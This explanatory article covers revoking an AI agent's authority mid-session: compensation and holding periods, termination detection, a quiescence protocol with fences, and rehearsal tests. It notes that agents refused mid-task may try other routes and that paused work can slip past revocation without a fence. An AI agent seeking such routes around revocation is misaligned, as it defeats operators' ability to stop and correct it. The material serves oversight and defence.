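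RAC, the software that Perera and colleagues built, logs an error and reports it to the user when a compensation fails. It treats tools with no known compensation as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For a revocation, that rule could hide the effects that need a person's attention. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unrecognised call as irreversible.

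### How well agents undo their own work

Agents rarely repair their mistakes without help. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer software, found that agents left to themselves restored earlier states less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit recovery instructions helped general-purpose models more than open models trained specifically for computer use. The latter may have benefited less because their training examples mainly showed agents moving forward through a task.

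RAC handles repairs itself rather than leaving them to the model. It logs every tool call, and after an error it retries, then looks for another tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. A developer can specify which tool undoes which, or have a language model infer the pairs. Perera and colleagues tested RAC on a task in which an agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two.

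| Approach | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with instructions to recover | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. The failures are still informative, because the task is about as simple as a saga can be. Neither the stronger model nor telling the agent to clean up helped. In another task with a permanent fault, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations when the researchers removed its limits. Automated repair should therefore have a limit on the number of attempts.

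Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, ran a harder test with GPT-4.1 on 30 customer-service tasks. They made each call fail with a 30% probability, and the faults could occur before an effect, after it or during a compensation. A run counted as clean only if the agent finished the task and left no duplicate or half-repaired effects. With Atomix, their transaction system, 17 of the 30 runs (57%) were clean, compared with 0% to 7% for saga-style compensation and most of the alternatives.

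One simpler method, restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work, did almost as well, with 16 clean runs. But a checkpoint restores the agent's own state and cannot recall an email the agent has sent. The researchers built simplified versions of the competing methods, so the results compare mechanisms more than finished products.

In all these tests, the agent still had its authority while it tried to recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None measured whether a system could undo a tool's side effects after the authority that permitted them had lapsed. The success rates above may therefore overstate how often repair would succeed after a revocation, when it must also start under a different identity and with incomplete knowledge of what the agent did.

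### Moving the commit point later

A *holding period* delays an effect that is hard to undo, so that someone can still cancel it. A mail service can wait before it sends a message, a shop can reserve money on a card before taking it, and a storage service can move deleted files to a recycle bin before erasing them.

The email shows how much difference a short delay could make. If the mail worker had been sending ten messages a second from the start, it sent the first at 13:59:48, 17 seconds before the fence took effect at 14:00:05. With a delay on every message, the number delivered before the fence would be:

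```
delivered  =  10/s × (17 s − hold)

no hold              170
10-second hold        70
17-second hold         0
```

The hold has to last long enough for people to notice the problem and install the fence. This session's operator reacted within seconds, but a mistake that people notice only after an hour needs a hold of more than an hour.

Atomix holds back irreversible actions until the whole transaction is ready to commit. When an agent books a trip, for example, the reservations go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, but the confirmation email waits. The agent receives a reply that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

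That result depends on developers labelling their tools correctly. If they mislabel an email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the message immediately. Holding effects as a group also doesn't guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. When Atomix releases several emails, some may be sent before a later one fails, and nothing at the level of the tool can prevent that.

The main drawback of a hold is that it delays legitimate actions too. A ten-minute wait hardly matters for a newsletter but makes a login code useless. While money or stock is reserved, nobody else can use it. The agent may also have to continue without the real result. For example, it can't get a reply to an email that hasn't been sent. Builders should therefore use long holds only for actions that are irreversible and not urgent, such as sending bulk email or permanently deleting data.

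A held effect, like any queued message, can still go ahead after the revocation. The hold only gives the operator more time to find and stop it.

### Repairing the refund, the file and the email

The colleague looks up `op-A` at the payment service and finds that the service committed the $480 refund at 14:00:01. The refund may still have been correct, so the colleague checks the customer's order, but finds nothing to justify it. A manager approves a new $480 charge, and the recovery identity sends it with the key `undo-op-A`. The company also explains the charge to the customer, who might otherwise dispute it as an unexpected payment. When the payment service confirms the charge, the colleague adds its identifier to the refund's start record.

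Before deleting the export's partial file, the colleague saves the storage service's access log, the best evidence of who has opened the file. Many storage services keep earlier versions of deleted files, so the colleague also removes those and disables any links to them. If the log shows that nobody outside the company read the file, deletion repairs the effect. If someone did, the company has disclosed customer data and must treat this as a breach.

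The correction goes only to the 170 people who received the email. The colleague takes their addresses from the mail service's delivery records rather than the agent's original list of 200, because a correction would tell the other 30 about an email they never saw. The recovery identity sends the correction with a separate key for each recipient. The correction cannot be unsent either, so the colleague sets a ten-minute hold on it and asks someone else to read it before it is sent.

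## Checking that nothing is left

With the repairs under way, the operator can see that the tool server has acknowledged the cancellation of the export (B), the detached process (F) has exited, every service refuses the revoked tokens, and the mail queue holds none of the session's messages. These four signs are accurate, but they don't show that the session has reached quiescence, because each leaves something unchecked.

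| Observation | What it establishes | What could still act |
|---|---|---|
| The server acknowledged the cancellation | It received the request | The work itself, and anything the work started |
| The process exited | One program on one machine has ended | Remote tasks, schedules and copies of its credentials |
| Services refuse the token | Nobody can make a new request with it | Requests that services accepted earlier, and credentials that someone obtained with the token |
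| The queue is empty | No message is waiting there | A message that a worker has already taken, or one that has yet to arrive |

Checking every service for unfinished work does not close these gaps, because work can also be on its way from one service to another.

### A message between two empty services

Suppose the export's code sends a last batch of customer records to the storage service without waiting for a reply, and then stops. Someone asks both services whether they have any unfinished work for the session:

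```
14:03:00.0   the tool server sends the last batch and stops
14:03:00.1   the tool server reports no unfinished work
14:03:00.2   the storage service reports no unfinished work
14:03:00.3   the batch arrives, and the storage service writes it
```

Both reports are true, because the tool server had finished and the storage service had not yet received anything. Zhu and Wang use a similar case to prove that accurate reports from each service, even when combined, may not accurately describe the whole system. The two services would have reported the same thing if the network had dropped the batch.

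A longer delay could do more damage. If a relay held the batch for an hour, the batch could arrive after the colleague had deleted the export's partial file. It could then create a new file of customer data that nobody was looking for.

### Termination detection

Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980 as *distributed termination detection*. In the usual model, a process is either active or passive. Only an active process can send messages, and a passive one becomes active only when it receives a message. The computation has terminated when every process is passive and no message is in transit.

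Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, consider a network in which work enters at one node, the gate, and spreads from there. Nodes must acknowledge every message they receive. When a message wakes an idle node, the node withholds its acknowledgement of that message until it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. Until then, it acknowledges any other message immediately. The gate therefore can't acknowledge the original message until all the work has ended. Under this rule, the tool server would still have been waiting for the storage service at 14:03:00.1 and could not have reported that it had finished.

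Zhu and Wang also draw on Friedemann Mattern, who in 1987 described methods that count messages instead. A collector asks every process how many messages it has sent and received, then compares the totals. One round of counting is not enough, because the processes answer at different times:

1. Q has sent a message to P, but it has not arrived. P answers that it has sent none and received none.
2. P receives the message and sends two to Q.
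3. Q receives one of the two, finishes with it, and answers that it has sent one and received one.

The totals agree at one message sent and one received, and both processes were idle when they replied, but another message is still on its way to Q. Mattern's method counts twice and accepts the result only if the sent and received totals are equal and stay the same in both rounds. Here, a second round would find three sent and two received.

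An idle (quiescent) system has not necessarily terminated, because it may still have an active schedule that can start new work. In the standard model of termination, only a message can wake a passive process, but the nightly job (D) would have started by itself at 02:00.

These methods also rely on every process following the rules. A compromised job could acknowledge a message early, so an operator needs evidence from the services that carry out the job's actions.

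### The quiescence protocol

Zhu and Wang's protocol accounts for messages in transit but follows the revoked grant instead of the activity of processes.

1. *Cut the grant.* One database transaction retires epoch *n*, raises the counter to *n* + 1 and freezes two lists. The *manifest* names every service, every place where an effect can commit and every channel between services. The other list names each message that services have already sent one another under the grant. After the cut, nobody can create or extend authority under epoch *n*, but work already under way continues.
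2. *Fence each service.* Each service verifies the cut and then starts refusing effects under epoch *n*. It may have accepted some effects after the cut but before its own fence. These are allowed, but each needs a receipt that identifies the operation, the effect and the authorization behind it.
3. *List the carriers.* Each service scans for anything that could still act under the grant, and gives each item a state. The item may have ended, lost every path to a further effect, committed before the fence, or moved to another valid grant. Otherwise it is open or unknown. A request to cancel it does not change its state.
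4. *Match the messages.* Every message on the frozen list needs exactly one final receipt, showing that the receiving service accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired under a deadline the service enforces. If the service accepted it, the receipt must name the work that the message became, and that work needs a final state of its own.
5. *Combine the reports.* Each service signs a report of its findings. A separate program checks that all the reports refer to the same cut and the same frozen lists, and returns a verdict.

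In the example, the mail service would produce a receipt for each of the 50 messages it sent between 14:00:00 and 14:00:05. It would show that a message went out before the fence by comparing their positions in its own log. The protocol never compares times from different services, so disagreement between their clocks cannot change whether an effect counts as before or after a fence.

The scan has to come after the fence, or new work could arrive somewhere the service had already searched. Step 4 would have caught the export's last batch, because the tool server's record of sending it would have had no matching receipt. The protocol matches individual identifiers instead of totals, so a duplicate of one message cannot offset the loss of another.

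Reports can arrive in any order, and an identical copy of a report changes nothing. If a service signs two different reports for the same check, the program keeps both as a conflict.

### Three verdicts

The program decides in a fixed order:

```
def verdict(manifest, sent, reports):
    if (open_work(reports)
            or effects_after_fence(reports)
            or known_unmatched(sent, reports)):
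        return "not quiescent"
    if (missing(manifest, reports)
            or unknown(reports)
            or conflicting(reports)):
        return "indeterminate"
    return "quiescent"
```

*Not quiescent* means that someone has identified a particular job, message or effect that breaks the guarantee, and the operator has to stop it. *Indeterminate* means that nobody has found one but the evidence is incomplete, and the operator has to find out more. A known open job makes the verdict *not quiescent* even if several other services have not replied, because their replies couldn't change it.

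#### Why a timeout is not evidence

A service that has been silent for an hour may still have work left to do, so a checker can't conclude from the silence alone that it has finished.

Zhu and Wang illustrate this with a service that can neither list its work nor refuse it. The service may have nothing left, or it may hold a delayed callback that will cause an effect later. An outside checker observes the same thing in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it answers "quiescent", it is wrong when there is a callback. Waiting longer does not distinguish the cases unless something limits how long the callback can be delayed.

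An expiry time is evidence that a credential is closed if the services enforce it. Even if they had never received the revocation of the cloud job's (C's) credential, the services would refuse the credential after 14:45, so the operator could treat it as closed once that time had passed, with an allowance for clock error. The expiry covers only the credential itself, so anything C started or obtained with it needs separate evidence.

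*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies the same distinction to record-keeping. A record that a deadline passed without an acknowledgement shows what the checker had received by then, but not whether the service got the instruction. Having no record shows even less. The draft also requires any claim that nothing happened to state what the observer looked for and over what period. Instead of "the export has stopped", a report would need to say something like "the storage service accepted no write to the export's folder between 14:10 and 14:40".

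The drawback of this strict rule is that the verdict can stay indeterminate forever if a service never responds. Zhu and Wang allow an organisation to escalate the problem or isolate the service, but not to change the verdict. A manager could still close the incident and accept the remaining risk, as long as the record keeps the original verdict.

### Tests without real services

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a working version of the protocol, and all had the expected outcome. Seven of them tested a late effect. A separate worker process first reported that it had scheduled the effect. The test then intervened, and the worker acknowledged a cancellation before it tried to commit.

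| Intervention | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a process that had loaded the old state | 1 | Refused |

Adding a fence stopped the scheduled effect. Without one, the effect still went through, even though the cut had already retired the epoch and so no new authority could appear.

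The other ten cases tested the verdicts and the records. The verdict was "not quiescent" when a job was open or a message was in transit, and "indeterminate" when a fence was missing or a service revealed nothing.

A second program, which shared no code with the first, recalculated the results from the logs and got the same result for all 17. Zhu and Wang then gave it 44 altered logs, and it rejected all of them. They had recalculated the checksums after each alteration, so the program could not detect the changes just by finding a broken checksum. One altered log moved the sending of a message to after the cut. Another moved a message's acceptance to after the end of the work that the message had supposedly become.

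The same researchers wrote the cases, the expected outcomes and both programs, so the agreement mainly shows that the code follows the protocol. Everything ran on one machine and contacted no outside service. The effects were harmless log entries, and names such as "MCP task" were only labels.

The tests therefore can't show whether a real mail service can list every message sent under one grant, whether a cloud provider's "terminated" status is accurate, or how long a verdict would take with dozens of services. Many services may not supply the evidence. Santos-Grueiro picked eight operations from a list of 16 to check that his analysis tool would stop when evidence was missing. It stopped on seven because the evidence did not establish how an effect could happen, which authorization it came from, or what the service's reply meant. He did not design the sample to measure how common this is,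 but it suggests that builders who try the protocol on existing services should expect many indeterminate verdicts at first.

### The inventory

Zhu and Wang prove that a "quiescent" verdict is correct if every effect under the grant passes through a fence, the cut and the fences survive a crash, the services report accurately, and, most importantly, the manifest is complete.

An incomplete manifest is especially dangerous because the protocol can't detect the omission. If the storage service isn't listed, the program never requests its report, and the verdict can be "quiescent" while the export is still writing. A listed service that doesn't reply would instead make the verdict indeterminate.

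Freezing the list prevents anyone from dropping a service because it failed to answer, and it lets others repeat the check. But as Abak points out, a list that is closed for one check may still not cover every route. Even if a service is listed, a path through it may be missing, as in Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka.

A builder can test the inventory by comparing records from independent sources. The start records show what the wrapper forwarded, the provider's bill shows what ran, and network logs show which addresses the session's machines contacted. A service that appears in only one of these sources needs an explanation.

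### Independent checks

Lu recommends an *independent verifier*, a program or person separate from whatever carried out the shutdown. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. In the example, someone other than the colleague who cancelled the jobs should also check that they have stopped. Lu would have the verifier check after an emergency shutdown, so that checking doesn't delay it, and again whenever the relevant configuration changes.

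The verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. It should also look for anything that could restart the work, such as saved instructions or an altered configuration file. If the revoked agent left a note in memory it shares with other agents, another agent could later read the note and follow it under its own valid grant. The revoked session would still be quiescent, because its grant did not authorize the new effect, but after a compromise the operator would want to find that note.

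Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) is a technical note about verifying the consequences of an agent that is being decommissioned. According to Zhu and Wang, its method, Bounded Agent Closure, groups the submitted evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, then checks it against a specification declared beforehand. For C, the specification might require evidence about its credential, its running containers, the changes it committed and its remaining retry settings. The method checks evidence but does not stop work or install fences, so Zhu and Wang regard it as a complement to their own protocol, which produces the evidence.

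### Rehearsing a revocation

Revoking a session and then trying a new request doesn't show whether work already past the permission check has stopped. In Santos-Grueiro's Kubernetes test, a new request failed, but an earlier one that had been paused after the check still went through.

His tests all follow one sequence, which a builder can adapt:

1. Choose a harmless effect, such as an email to a test address. Run it once without revoking anything, to confirm that it happens and that the test can detect it.
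2. Start it again and pause it after the permission check but before the commit point.
3. Revoke the session with the same procedure that the operator would use in an emergency.
4. Wait until the system gives its usual sign of success.
5. Release the paused work.
6. Look for the effect at the service that would commit it, and keep looking for a period set in advance.
7. Repeat the test while another session is working, and confirm that its work still finishes.

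Pausing is worth the trouble because it creates the bad timing on every run, while random trials may miss it if the dangerous moment is short. If a late effect occurs at random in 5% of revocations, 30 random trials have about a one-in-five chance of missing it (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

This step is also the hardest to arrange. Santos-Grueiro paused the work in Kubernetes with an approval hook, and in NATS by holding back the program that had received the message. Builders can stop their own worker in a debugger or put a delaying proxy in front of a service. They can't pause code inside an outside payment company, so they would need to test against a stand-in, which leaves the company's real behaviour untested.

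One pause point is not enough, so the builder should also try pausing a request in the queue, just after a worker has taken it, and immediately before the commit. In other runs, the builder can restart a worker that has loaded the old epoch, or prevent the revocation from reaching one service. To test schedules, the builder can create a job due a few minutes after the revocation and watch until that time has passed.

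Some rehearsals should include a live agent, because it may try another route when refused. When Liu and colleagues revoked an agent mid-task, they detected effects by comparing the state of the files and reading the position of the database's own write log.

If an effect occurs after revocation in a rehearsal, it proves that a path is still open. When no such effect occurs, the result covers only the paths, timings and configuration that the builder tried. Santos-Grueiro says his own tests cannot rule out other paths.

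#### What to measure

The most important number is how often the checker returned "quiescent" but an effect followed. A checker could keep that number at zero by never returning "quiescent", so the builder also needs to record how many verdicts were indeterminate and for how long.

Several other measurements help to locate a weakness:

- Effects that commit between the revocation and each service's fence show the cost of delay.
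- Any effect that commits after the fence means that the fence has failed.
- The time until the last service refuses each credential, and until each job reports that it has stopped, shows where the revocation is slow.
- To test the search for unrecorded work, a colleague can start some jobs without telling the operator, and count how many the operator finds.
- Valid work that the revocation interrupts shows whether it reaches too far. An operator who stops every job in the company will leave nothing behind, but will also do a lot of damage.

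### The verdict on each of the six items

The table gives the state of the session after the colleague has searched the logs and a second person has checked the results.

| Item | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: $480 refund | The payment service committed it at 14:00:01 and would answer a repeat of `op-A` with the same result. The tool server has no retry waiting. | Quiescent |
| B: Customer export | The task has reported itself cancelled since 14:03. The storage service has not confirmed that it refuses further writes. | Indeterminate |
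| C: Cloud job | The provider has terminated the job, and retries are off. Services have refused its credential since 14:02. The searches found no machines or credentials that it had created. | Quiescent |
| D: Nightly job | The schedule is gone, the old key no longer works, and no run is in progress. | Quiescent |
| E: Email to 200 people | The mail service delivered 170 messages and refused 30. It has rejected the old epoch since 14:00:05. | Quiescent |
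| F: Detached process | The process ended at 14:00:10 and has not restarted. Services have refused its token since 14:02, and none has an unfinished request from it. | Quiescent |
| Whole session | The export is unresolved. | Indeterminate |

An operator can conclude before 02:00 that the nightly job won't run, because neither its schedule nor a working key remains. Looking at the scheduler's log the next morning is still an easy way to check this.

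The export is indeterminate because the tool server kept no record of the individual batches it sent, so nobody can rule out that one is still in transit. It would be "not quiescent" if someone had found such a batch. The colleague can't settle the matter by revoking the credential that the export used for writing, because it belongs to the tool server and other sessions need it. Instead, the colleague asks the storage service to deny all writes to the export's folder.

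The storage service has to confirm both that the new rule is in place and that no earlier write is unfinished, because a write could be paused like the one in Kafka. The colleague then checks the folder again in case a late batch has recreated the deleted file. If the folder is empty, the export and the session both become quiescent.
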